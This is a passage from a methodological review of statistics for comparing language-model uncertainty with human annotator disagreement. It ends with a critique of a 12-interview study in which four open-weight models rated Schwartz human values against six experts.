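Shrinking every standard deviation in proportion does not change rho. Low spread could reduce rho only by changing the ranking, for example if several small standard deviations fell to zero and became tied. Kostina and colleagues suggest that two of their models did not match the experts' uncertainty structure because the models were overconfident, but overconfidence would explain a low rho only if it changed the ranking in this way.

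Rho also doesn't reflect how far apart the ranked values are. If the experts' standard deviations are 0.10, 0.11 and 0.50 and the model's are 0.10, 0.49 and 0.50, rho is 1, although the experts are divided on one category and the model varies widely on two. A Pearson correlation of the variances keeps this information, and is 0.72 for the five values.

### Uncertainty magnitude: the median standard deviation

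The experts' standard deviations for the five categories, from smallest to largest, are 0, 0, 0.37, 0.47 and 0.50, so their median is 0.37. The model's are 0, 0, 0.33, 0.43 and 0.48, so its median is 0.33.

The gap between the experts' median standard deviation (0.37) and the model's (0.33) comes entirely from the sizes of the groups. Both medians correspond to one dissenting answer, out of six for the experts and eight, one per prompt, for the model. By this measure the model is slightly overconfident relative to the experts, meaning that its answers vary less than theirs, but with so few raters a small difference between medians is weak evidence of that.

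The median does not show which categories are uncertain. The experts could swap their answers on Security and Hedonism without changing it. It also does not depend on how uncertain the most disputed categories are, and it is zero whenever more than half of the categories are undisputed. That is likely with a long list of labels, since most clearly won't apply to a given text. The mean standard deviation avoids this problem. In the example, it is 0.27 for the experts and 0.25 for the model.

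### Right or wrong structure, right or wrong magnitude

Rho and the median measure different things, so four combinations are possible. Suppose the experts' standard deviations on three categories are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with a median of 0.3.

| Structure | Magnitude | Model's standard deviations | Rho | Model's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 | 1 | 0.15 |
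| Wrong | Right | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | −1 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | −1 | 0.15 |

A model whose uncertainty has the right structure but the wrong magnitude is still useful for deciding what people should check first, because it ranks the categories correctly by uncertainty. Its standard deviations are too small to estimate how much people would disagree, but doubling them would fix that.

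The wrong structure with the right magnitude is easier to overlook. A researcher who compared only the overall spread would conclude that the model is as uncertain as the experts, and might use it to select doubtful cases for review. Reviewers would then mostly see cases from the category on which the experts agreed most. Krippendorff's alpha would not reveal the problem because it also measures only overall agreement. Rescaling does not help, because multiplying every standard deviation by the same positive number preserves their order. When both structure and magnitude are wrong, doubling the standard deviations corrects the median but leaves rho at −1.

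### Distances between distributions

Cosine similarity is not the only way to compare average answers. Many researchers treat the shares as a probability distribution over labels and measure the distance between the two distributions. The simplest measure is *total variation distance*:

TV = ½ Σ |aₖ − bₖ|

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

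The shares must add up to 1, so each share in the five-value example must first be divided by three. The distance is then 0.15. Unlike a cosine of 0.93, this has a direct interpretation, because it means that moving about 15% of the model's picks from Security and Benevolence to Hedonism would reproduce the experts' profile.

The distance can be misleading if the model's probabilities are not first rescaled to add up to 1. In a test reported in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), the raw probabilities that a model gave to the listed answers added up to nearly 0, so the distance could hardly exceed 0.5, even for a model that had missed every answer. When the researchers grouped 100 generated answers and made the shares add up to 1, the untuned model had the maximum distance of 1 on about 30% of the questions.

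*Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two, mₖ = (aₖ + bₖ)/2:

JS = ½ Σ aₖ log₂(aₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ bₖ log₂(bₖ/mₖ)

Terms with a share of zero count as zero. This measure also runs from 0 to 1, and its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. The five-value example has a divergence of 0.03 and a distance of 0.19. Both measures are abbreviated JSD. Riedler and colleagues report the distance, while *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the divergence, so their figures are not directly comparable.

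The Jensen–Shannon measures give extra weight to cases where one side never uses a label that the other does. If annotators split 60/40 and a model always gives the majority label, the total variation distance is 0.40 and the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.49. If the annotators split 50/50 and the model splits 90/10, the total variation distance is again 0.40, but the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.38.

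Even a perfect model of public opinion would show some error when compared with a small panel. If a population is evenly split on a yes/no question, the share of "yes" answers among six people drawn from it will typically differ from one half by about 0.2. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) allowed for this by using a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each pair of sentences. The researchers drew 20 of the 100 labels for each pair and measured how far the distribution of these labels was from that of the full set. On many pairs, RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, had much larger errors than the samples of 20 people.

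A model's answers can be close to the human labels without having the right uncertainty structure. Inoshita and colleagues had four models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments and built each model's distribution from 40 answers per comment. Qwen3-8B was closest to the human labels, with an average divergence of 0.45, against 0.56 to 0.59 for the other three. But all four were about equally poor at varying their answers more on the comments that people disagreed about, with rho between 0.20 and 0.24.

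Inoshita and colleagues attribute Qwen's shorter distance to cautious answers that avoid large errors. Caution may explain only part of it, because Qwen also did best on another of their tests. For each emotion, they measured the correlation across comments between the share of annotators who chose it and the share of the model's answers that included it. The correlation averaged 0.32 for Qwen and between 0.27 and 0.30 for the other models.

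### Categories within an item, or items across a dataset

Kostina and colleagues compute rho over the values within each interview and average the results over 12 interviews. This measures whether the model is uncertain about the values that people dispute in a given interview. Inoshita and colleagues reduce each comment to a single entropy and compute rho over the comments, so their figure concerns which comments in a dataset are disputed. Papers can describe either measurement as showing whether a model is uncertain where people are, even though the two are different.

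A model can match the experts' uncertainty structure but not their uncertainty magnitude. Suppose the experts' standard deviations on three values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for one interview and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for another. The model's are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for the first and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the second. Rho is 1 within each interview, but the model's answers vary more on the first interview, where the experts agreed more. Its average standard deviation there is 0.4, while theirs is 0.2.

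Suppose the model's standard deviations are instead 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the first interview and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the second. Its average standard deviation for each interview equals the experts', but rho within each interview is −1.

The right comparison depends on the use. A team that can reread only some interviews needs to know which ones are disputed, while a team that will discuss every interview may want to know which values to focus on. The comparison within an interview can also give a model credit for variation that doesn't depend on what the speaker said. If experts usually disagree about Security, a model whose answers always vary on Security will get some credit in every interview.

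The studies also differ in how many data points each correlation uses. Kostina and colleagues calculated each rho within an interview from ten values, so a change in one or two ranks can move it a good deal. Riedler and colleagues compared 13 models with people on 225 items, each of which asked whether a statement follows from a short text or an image. They correlated the entropy of each model's probabilities with two measures of human uncertainty: the entropy of the five labels people gave, and how unsure those people said they were. Taking both measures together, the median rho was 0.24 for texts and 0.15 for images. Five people choosing among three labels can split in only five ways, from 5-0-0 to 2-2-1, so many items had the same label entropy.

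When each item can have several labels, a comparison across items requires a single score per item. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, studied posts and arguments that people had labelled for moral concerns or personal values. They calculated the entropy of the yes/no answers for each label and averaged it over the labels. The average measures how disputed an item is, but not which labels are disputed. If annotators split over whether a tweet is about care, and a model's answers split just as evenly over whether it is about loyalty, the tweet gets the same score for the annotators and the model.

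The test that Inoshita and colleagues ran for each emotion compares shares instead of spreads, so it does not measure uncertainty structure. Its results ranged from 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude and from 0.06 to 0.18 for realization, depending on the model. The models therefore recognise gratitude much better than realization, but the test does not show whether their answers vary where people disagree.

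### VarCorr and DistAlign

Studies that compare yes/no labels across a dataset often use a related pair of measures, which Ni and colleagues call VarCorr and DistAlign. For item d, let p_d be the share of annotators who answered "yes" and q_d the share that the model predicts. Over N items,

VarCorr = Pearson correlation of p_d(1 − p_d) with q_d(1 − q_d)

DistAlign = (1/N) Σ |p_d − q_d|

A high VarCorr is good, and so is a low DistAlign, despite its name.

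VarCorr comes from Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*. They trained a model to predict separately how each of 18 annotators would label a post for hate speech. They took the variance of those predictions as the model's uncertainty and correlated it with the variance of the annotators' actual labels. The posts had about three labels each. With exactly three, the human variance is either 0 or 0.22, so the correlation mostly measured whether the model's variance was higher on divided posts than on unanimous ones.

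With two labels, total variation distance is |p − q|, so DistAlign is the average total variation distance. Ni and colleagues adopted the measure from research on predicting how groups of people answer questions. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) ranks models by the same average distance. The best scores on two of its question sets, 0.37 and 0.21, give an idea of what counts as good.

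Ni and colleagues use a few small examples to show that neither measure can replace the other. The table adds the resulting scores.

| Annotators' shares | Model's shares | VarCorr | DistAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | undefined for one item | 0.60 |
| 0.33, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.33 (prediction A) | −1 | 0.07 |
| 0.33, 0.40 | 0.15, 0.40 (prediction B) | 1 | 0.09 |

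In the first row, the model correctly varies more on the second item but greatly underestimates the disagreement on both. In the second row, its variance is exactly right, but its answer is the opposite of the majority's. Prediction A is closer to the annotators' shares than prediction B, but A gets the order of the two items wrong. With two items, a correlation is always 1 or −1 (or undefined, if the model or the annotators have equal variances on both items), so the examples show that the measures can conflict but not how often they do on real data.

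VarCorr measures uncertainty structure across items. Like rho, it stays the same if every model variance is halved, so it does not measure magnitude. DistAlign responds to magnitude, but it cannot separate an error in magnitude from an error in the average answer. Suppose 60% of annotators say "yes". A model that predicts 90% and a model that predicts 30% are both off by 0.30. The first has the right majority but far too little variance (0.09, against the annotators' 0.24). The second has almost the right variance (0.21) but the wrong majority. To find out whether a model is more or less certain than people, a researcher still has to compare their average variances.

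### Two meanings of overconfidence

"Overconfident" can mean that a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy, or that its answers vary less than those of human judges. A model can be overconfident in one sense but not the other.

Suppose that on each of many posts, 60% of annotators say "offensive" and 40% say "not offensive", and a model answers "offensive" under every prompt. If the majority label counts as correct, the model is 100% confident and right 100% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But it is overconfident relative to the annotators, because the standard deviation of its answers is zero and theirs is 0.49. If it answered "not offensive" every time, it would be overconfident relative to both its accuracy and the annotators.

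Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, use the word in the second sense. They want a model's confidence in its label to equal the share of annotators who chose that label. In the example, the confidence is 1 and the share is 0.6, so the error is 0.4. Their error measure is again the total variation distance, so it also penalises a model for choosing the wrong label. A model that output "not offensive" with a confidence of 0.6 would have an error of 0.2, although its level of uncertainty is right.

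Researchers usually measure the first kind of overconfidence with *expected calibration error*. They sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_g/N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total.

A model that reproduces the annotators' split exactly counts as underconfident by this measure. Baan and colleagues calculated that its calibration error is 0.25 on sentence pairs that had divided earlier annotators. It always gets the majority label right, but it gives that label a probability of only about 75% on average, the same as the share of annotators who chose it. RoBERTa scored better, with an error of 0.14, even though it was right on only 74% of the pairs.

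They then applied *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less even by the same rule. RoBERTa's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03. Its average total variation distance from the human labels fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and its match with people worsened on many of the pairs where it had been almost exact.

To see the direction of the error, they subtracted the entropy of the human labels from the entropy of the model's probabilities. The correction raised the average difference from −0.26 to 0.12, so RoBERTa went from being more certain than the annotators to being less certain. The correction therefore overshot on this kind of overconfidence, although it nearly eliminated the other kind.

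The entropy difference measures the magnitude of uncertainty for a single item, and its sign shows whether the model is over- or underconfident, which a distance cannot show. But it does not reflect which labels are uncertain. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates this weakness with three different distributions that have the same entropy. If people split 60/30/10 over three labels and a model splits 10/60/30, the difference is zero, although half of the probability is on the wrong labels.

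The two meanings of overconfidence conflict only because the majority label counts as the correct answer. If the correct answer were instead the label of a randomly chosen annotator, the model that always answers "offensive" would be 100% confident but right only 60% of the time, which is overconfident in both senses. A model that answered "offensive" with 60% confidence would be well calibrated in both senses.

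Annotators can disagree with each other even when they are individually fairly confident. Riedler and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each label from 1 to 6. On the text items, average confidence was 5.4 when all five annotators agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two. A model that gives the same label every time is overconfident as a replacement for a divided panel, but it may be behaving much like a single annotator. Whether that is a fault depends on which of the two the researcher wants it to replace.

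## How the comparison measures can mislead

Rho, cosine similarity and the median standard deviation can make a model and experts seem to agree when they don't, or can hide real agreement. Calculations below without a named source are new and apply standard formulas to invented numbers, mostly those of the five-value example.

### Undisputed categories can raise rho

In the five-value example, rho falls from 0.58 to −1 without Achievement and Power, two values on which the experts and the model are each unanimous.

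A longer list of values makes the problem worse. Suppose the list grows to ten, and neither the experts nor the model ever picks any of the five new values. Seven values now have a standard deviation of zero for both the experts and the model. Rho rises to 0.93, although the three disputed values are still in reverse order.

The rho of 0.93 correctly reflects that the model's answers vary on the same three values that divide the experts. But most readers would take it to mean that the model also ranks those three correctly. Researchers can avoid this misreading by reporting a second rho for the contested values alone, meaning those on which either the experts or the model vary. Including only the values that divide the experts would hide cases where the model's answers vary on something the experts find obvious. The second rho needs averaging over many interviews, because a model that ranked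 three values at random would score −1 one time in six.

Another remedy is to treat ties differently. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021), which develops statistics for comparing brain activity with models, uses rho-a, the average rho when tied values are ordered at random. In the ten-value case, rho-a is 0.61. Kendall's tau-a instead counts pairs of values. The experts and the model order 21 of the 45 pairs the same way and three in opposite ways, and the rest are ties, so tau-a is (21 − 3)/45, or 0.40. Both statistics reduce the problem without removing it, because all 21 matching pairs contain one disputed value and one undisputed value.

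Ties in only one of the two sets of scores lower rho. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, each item has five human labels, which allow few levels of entropy, and 105 of the 225 text items tie at zero. If a model's scores have no ties, the ties among the human scores lower the highest possible rho by only about 0.07, so ties explain little of the low correlations in that study.

Rho is undefined if a model's uncertainty never varies. Riedler and colleagues also measured uncertainty by counting the labels that a statistical procedure could not rule out, and for one model, Molmo2-8B, that count was one for every text. Leaving such cases out of an average can remove the most overconfident results.

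Baan and colleagues propose a different score, the share of items on which a model ranks the labels in the same order as the annotators. They leave open how to handle ties between labels. This matters little with 100 annotators, but in the data of Riedler and colleagues at least two labels tie on 118 of the 225 texts, usually because nobody chose them.

### What an uninformative answer would score

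Suppose a profile gives all five values in the example the same share, 0.6. Its cosine similarity with the experts' profile is

3 / (√5 × 1.546) = 0.87

The model scored 0.93, only 0.06 more than a profile that contains no information about the interview.

The same calculation gives a minimum score for any equal profile. If each expert picks k of m values, the experts' shares add up to k. No share exceeds 1, so their squares add up to at most k. Therefore

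cosine of an equal profile = k / (√m × √Σaₖ²) ≥ √(k/m)

When each expert picks three of ten values, a profile that weights all ten equally has a cosine of at least √0.3, or about 0.55, with the experts' profile. The cosine is this low only when the experts are unanimous. When they disagree, their profile is flatter and the cosine is higher, so a high cosine is easiest to get on the interviews where the experts disagreed most.

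Scoring higher than an equal profile is not a strict enough test, because some values are common in every interview. Suppose all the experts pick Security, Achievement and Benevolence for one interview, and Security, Achievement and Hedonism for another. A model gives the first set both times. Its cosines are 1 and 0.67, which average 0.83, well above the equal profile's 0.55. But the average is still 0.83 if a researcher compares the model's profile for each interview with the experts' profile for the other, so the score is no evidence that the model distinguishes the two interviews.

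A study can report both baselines beside the model's score. Shuffling profiles between interviews also gives a baseline for rho. Kostina and colleagues report neither baseline.

A model can get closer to the distribution of human labels just by being less certain about everything. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a small language model on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled. One version learned from the majority label with 20% of the probability spread evenly over all three labels. This flattening lowered the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human labels, another measure of distance between distributions, from 0.226 to 0.175. But the correlation between the model's entropy and the entropy of the human labels barely changed, from 0.487 to 0.483, because the flattening was the same for every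 pair. Training on the actual shares of the 100 labels improved both measures, with a divergence of 0.136 and a correlation of 0.643.

Measures of spread also have a baseline above zero, because random sampling produces some variation. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions and measured how much a model's accuracy on each question changed. They resampled answers to the unaltered questions to estimate how much accuracy would change by chance. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the average change was 6.6 percentage points, of which chance accounted for 5.3.

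### Spread that depends on the average

For yes/no picks, the share determines the standard deviation, so a good cosine and a good rho are not two independent pieces of evidence.

For values picked less than half the time, the standard deviation rises with how often they are picked, so ranking them by uncertainty is the same as ranking them by popularity. With three picks from ten values, a value is picked 30% of the time on average, and at most five can be picked more than half the time. A high rho may then show only that the values the model picks more often are also the ones the experts pick more often.

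Printing the shares next to the standard deviations shows this, as does counting how often the experts' share and the model's share are on the same side of one half. In the five-value example, they are on opposite sides for Hedonism.

Running each prompt several times also helps, because it shows how much of the variance is between prompts and how much is within them, which the average does not determine. Asking each expert to label the same interview twice would allow the same split for people, though it would cost more.

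On a rating scale, the average answer limits the spread but does not fully determine it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can be as high as 2 when the average is 3, but no higher than 0.87 when the average is 4.8. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar limit for accuracy. GPT-4.1 answered only 3.8% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly, so its accuracy had little room to change. The average change was 1.0 point after subtracting the effect of chance. To test whether such limits explained their results, Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with log-odds, a scale that stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1.

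Two measures can also be correlated because they come from the same answers. Zhang and colleagues correlated a model's uncertainty on the unaltered question with the squared change in its accuracy when the question was altered. Rho was 0.66 when both measures used the same answers to the unaltered question, and 0.21 when they used separate ones. A chance mistake on an easy question makes the model look uncertain and also makes its accuracy appear to change. Some of the drop in rho may instead come from splitting the answers, which leaves fewer for each measure. To relate a model's spread to its errors in an annotation study, a researcher can measure the spread on half of the prompts and the errors on the other half.

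### Few judges and few prompts

Suppose one in five of all experts would pick a certain value for an interview. Six experts will all leave it out 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Similarly, a model that picks a value with probability 0.2 under each prompt will leave it out under all eight prompts 17% of the time (0.8⁸). In both cases, the value will look undisputed.

Small panels can also rank values in the wrong order of disagreement. The true standard deviation of this value is 0.4, but a panel of six experts can produce only 0, 0.37, 0.47 or 0.50. If this value is compared with one on which experts in general are evenly split, a panel of six will rank the less disputed value as more disputed 13% of the time, and the two will tie another 23% of the time.

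Disagreement also looks smaller on average in a small panel. With n judges, the formula that divides by n gives an average variance of (n − 1)/n times the true one. The average is therefore a sixth too low with six experts and an eighth too low with eight prompts. Dividing by n − 1 corrects the average variance but cannot fix the ranking. Entropy also shrinks in smaller panels. When Riedler and colleagues removed one of the five votes on each text, the average entropy fell from 0.468 to 0.430, although the texts and people were the same.

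Kohli measured how quickly adding annotators helps, using the dataset with 100 labels per sentence pair. The second column of the table shows how well the entropy of a few labels tracks the entropy of all 100. The other two columns show how much of the benefit of training on all 100 labels remains when a model trains on fewer.

| Labels per pair | Correlation with entropy of all 100 | Share of the gain in distance | Share of the gain in entropy correlation |
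|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 94% | 89% |

The distance depends mostly on the share of the most common label, which a few people can estimate well. Entropy also depends on the rarer labels, which a small panel often misses. It therefore takes more annotators to estimate which items people dispute than to estimate the typical answer. Kohli estimates that finding the disputed items takes about 20 to 50 annotators and finding the typical answer takes 10, and notes that most benchmarks use three to five.

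The exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. The dataset contains only pairs that earlier annotators disagreed on, so their entropies may be harder to tell apart than those of a mixture of clear and unclear items. But the small samples came from the same 100 labels, which raises the correlations slightly. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reached a similar figure with a measure of whether ratings fall into opposing camps, finding that 20 annotators per comment are typically enough to link such splits to groups of annotators.

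Ni and colleagues exclude items with fewer than four annotators, because one wrong click among three annotators can look like disagreement. The rule helps only a little, since one wrong click among four still produces a variance of 0.19, compared with 0.22 among three.

### How noise lowers a correlation

A measurement's *reliability* is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between items, with the rest coming from chance. Chance errors increase the variance of both measurements. If the errors on the two sides are independent, they do not increase the covariance, so the correlation shrinks:

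observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the experts' standard deviations have a reliability of 0.6 and the model's have 0.7, a model with exactly the right uncertainty structure would score about √(0.6 × 0.7), or 0.65. An observed correlation of 0.45 would correspond to a true one of about 0.69. The formula is approximate here because it applies to ordinary correlations, not rank correlations, and because the errors in a standard deviation depend on its true size.

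By Kohli's figures, a model whose entropy exactly equalled that of all 100 annotators would correlate at only 0.44 with the entropy of three of their labels. The low correlations that Riedler and colleagues found with five labels may therefore understate how well the models track human disagreement, but the true relationship is probably still not strong.

A model's reliability needs measuring too. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the formula above to set a ceiling for models that predict how authentic people find images, and estimates each model's reliability by comparing ten separately trained copies. In a study of prompts, a researcher could compare the spread across one half of the prompts with the spread across the other.

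Reliability can also help show that a low correlation isn't caused by noise. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that changes in accuracy on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. Within each model, the changes measured on one half of the answers had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.87 with those measured on the other half. Two models with reliabilities of 0.60 could still have a correlation of up to 0.60, so noise doesn't explain the zero. On GPQA, the reliability for gpt-oss-120b was only 0.22, so a weak correlation with another model there would be much weaker evidence that their changes are unrelated.

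### Human ceilings

Splitting the annotators in half gives an estimate of the human side's reliability. For six experts, a researcher divides them into two groups of three, calculates each group's standard deviation for every value, and correlates the two lists. There are ten ways to make the split, and averaging over them gives a correlation r. This is the reliability of three experts, so the researcher uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of all six:

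reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The square root of the reliability is the *human ceiling*, the highest correlation a noise-free model could be expected to reach with this panel.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) gives an example using average ratings of how safe streets look. The two halves of the ratings correlated at 0.356, which gives a reliability of 0.525 and a ceiling of about 0.72 (the paper prints 0.737). The model's correlation of 0.262 is low compared with 1, and is still only about a third of the ceiling. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, so by the general Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 25 ratings per image.

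With six experts, the split-half method gives only a rough ceiling for disagreement, rougher than for averages. The standard deviation of three yes-or-no answers can only be 0 or 0.47, so the scores from each half of the panel can only separate disputed values from undisputed ones. The Spearman–Brown formula also assumes that the full score is the average of the two halves, which is not true of a standard deviation.

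Some studies use a different ceiling, the correlation between one annotator and the rest. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports this as the level of a typical person and separately estimates the level of an ideal model with no noise of its own. A model can exceed the typical person's level without being better than people, because averaging its answers over several prompts removes noise that a single person's answers still contain. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) also uses ceilings that compare individuals with the group, and warns that models may exceed these ceilings because they are only estimates. One person's set of labels has no spread, so a ceiling for uncertainty structure has to compare groups.

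If the same annotators are used to set the ceiling and to score the model, their chance errors can affect both. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses half of the annotators to set the ceiling and the other half to score the model. It treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a sign of a mistake, such as leaked test labels, rather than of superhuman performance.

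With 100 labels per item, Baan and colleagues could compare large groups directly. Across the dataset, two sets of 20 labels per item had almost the same distribution of distances from the full 100, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.004. For RoBERTa, the divergence was 0.688, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.611. The sets of 20 were part of the 100, which makes the human result slightly too good, but this effect is far too small to explain the gap.

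Kostina and colleagues report a human ceiling for how well models match the experts' top three values, but none for cosine similarity or rho. Without a ceiling for rho, a reader cannot tell how much of a low rho is due to the model and how much to the panel having only six experts.

### What a bootstrap covers

To calculate a confidence interval, Kostina and colleagues repeatedly draw interviews at random from their 12, with duplicates allowed, and recalculate the result each time. This procedure, called a *bootstrap*, estimates how much the result would change with other interviews of the same kind. It keeps the same six experts and eight prompts, so the interval does not include the uncertainty from choosing them. It also cannot correct for ties or a high baseline, because every resample has the same problems.

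Schütt and colleagues show that resampling people and items together produces intervals that are too wide. The variance of a result has a part from the choice of people, a part from the choice of items, and a part from noise. Each bootstrap over a single factor already includes the noise once, and a bootstrap over both includes it three times. They correct for this by combining all three estimates:

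corrected variance = 2 × (people only + items only) − both together

Suppose people contribute 4 units of variance, items 3 and noise 2. Resampling people gives 4 + 2 = 6, resampling items gives 3 + 2 = 5, and resampling both gives 4 + 3 + 3 × 2 = 13. The corrected figure is 2 × (6 + 5) − 13 = 9, which equals the true total, 4 + 3 + 2.

Resampling people with repeats also makes their disagreement look smaller than it is. When six experts are drawn from six with repeats allowed, someone is usually drawn more than once, and a person always agrees with their own duplicate. On average, this removes another sixth of the variance. Leaving out one expert at a time avoids duplicates and shows whether the result depends on one person. Resampling prompts has the same problem. In addition, eight prompts designed by a researcher are not a random sample of all possible wordings.

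More annotators per item would help more than a better interval, and this need not increase the total number of responses. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated ways to divide a fixed number of human responses among items when comparing two models. Collecting as many as 100 responses on each of fewer items could give more reproducible results than collecting a few on each of many. Baan and colleagues recommend collecting several labels per item on at least a small test set.

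## A test against six experts reading interviews for human values

The study by Kostina and colleagues covers only 12 interviews, and its figures do not support all of its conclusions.

### The interviews and the ten values

Interviewers asked people in China about their hopes, their anxieties and the social problems their families faced. Translators put the Chinese conversations into English. Investors use such interviews to understand what consumers want. People seldom state their values outright, so a reader has to infer them.

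Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, independently annotated every interview. They marked the most prominent of 58 narrow values, each belonging to one of ten broad values. A majority vote then determined the top three broad values for each interview.

The ten values come from a psychological theory. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines each one by the goal behind it:

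| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success through visible competence |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms |
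| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows well |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, roughly in this order, with Universalism next to Self-direction. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, and opposite values tend to conflict. A father who wants his son to take a steady government job might be expressing Security, Conformity or Benevolence, so careful experts can disagree about which.

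The experts' alpha of 0.389 is low, but other annotators also disagree when labelling these values. *Whose Values?* (2025) reports low agreement among 1,079 people who labelled them in social media posts. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had two people choose one value for each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The two agreed on only 62% of them, even though the selection method favoured clear examples.

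### Four models under eight configurations

The four models were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and a small model that Kostina and colleagues call DeepSeek. All four have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Unsloth's documentation page, *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B*, describes the DeepSeek model as a Llama model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. It has 8 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, so the small model's results are weak evidence about the larger one.

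There were four prompts:

- The baseline prompt asked the model to rank the ten values and explain its choices.
- The profile prompt added a short summary of the speaker's background.
- A third prompt added the profile and told the model to stay objective, because no value is good or bad.
- The bottom-up prompt started from the 58 narrow values, as the experts had.

Each prompt ran once on whole transcripts and once on transcripts split into segments of about 5,000 tokens, which gave eight configurations. For split transcripts, another prompt combined the answers from the segments. Only the top three values in each final ranking counted towards accuracy.

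### Average answers, structure and magnitude

The table shows the results with 95% intervals, which Kostina and colleagues calculated by resampling the interviews. Cosine compares average answers, rho compares uncertainty structure, and the median standard deviation measures uncertainty magnitude. Alpha measures agreement among a model's answers across the eight configurations or, in the last row, among the experts.

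| | Cosine | Rho | Median standard deviation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.833 (0.793–0.868) | 0.457 (0.345–0.579) | 0.202 (0.133–0.270) | 0.548 |
| Mistral | 0.817 (0.741–0.879) | 0.379 (0.220–0.532) | 0.280 (0.232–0.314) | 0.393 |
| Llama | 0.795 (0.732–0.856) | 0.328 (0.257–0.400) | 0.147 (0.089–0.205) | 0.540 |
| DeepSeek | 0.552 (0.454–0.645) | 0.309 (0.135–0.469) | 0.254 (0.199–0.303) | 0.128 |
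| Experts | – | – | 0.252 (0.155–0.338) | 0.389 |

Kostina and colleagues conclude that most of the models come close to the experts' average answers but not to their uncertainty structure. They describe Qwen as the best on both. DeepSeek's cosine is clearly lower than the others, but the rest of the ranking is uncertain because the cosine intervals of the other three models overlap, and so do the rho intervals of all four.

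A rho of 0.457 is also hard to judge. All four intervals for rho exclude zero, but values that rarely come up in any interview can raise rho by themselves. There is no human ceiling for rho either. If six experts are as noisy as the small panels in Kohli's data, even a model with exactly the right structure would score well below 1. The gap between Qwen's cosine and its rho therefore doesn't show that Qwen is worse at structure than at average answers.

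### Accuracy against the human ceiling

Kostina and colleagues also compared each model's top three values with the experts' majority choice, using three scores. For two lists of three values, F1 is the share of values that match. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared values divided by the number that appear in either list. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) also takes order into account, with the most weight on the top of the list. They calculated the human ceiling by comparing each expert with the combined choice of the other five, so it represents a typical single expert's score.

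The table gives the scores as percentages. The two rows of averages are calculated from the published figures.

| | F1 | Jaccard | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 56.6 | 44.0 | 37.1 |
| Llama | 52.1 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| Mistral | 50.3 | 38.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek | 24.9 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Average of the four models | 46.0 | 34.7 | 30.0 |
| Average majority vote of three models | 55.5 | 42.7 | 40.3 |
| Experts | 58.2 | 44.5 | 52.0 |

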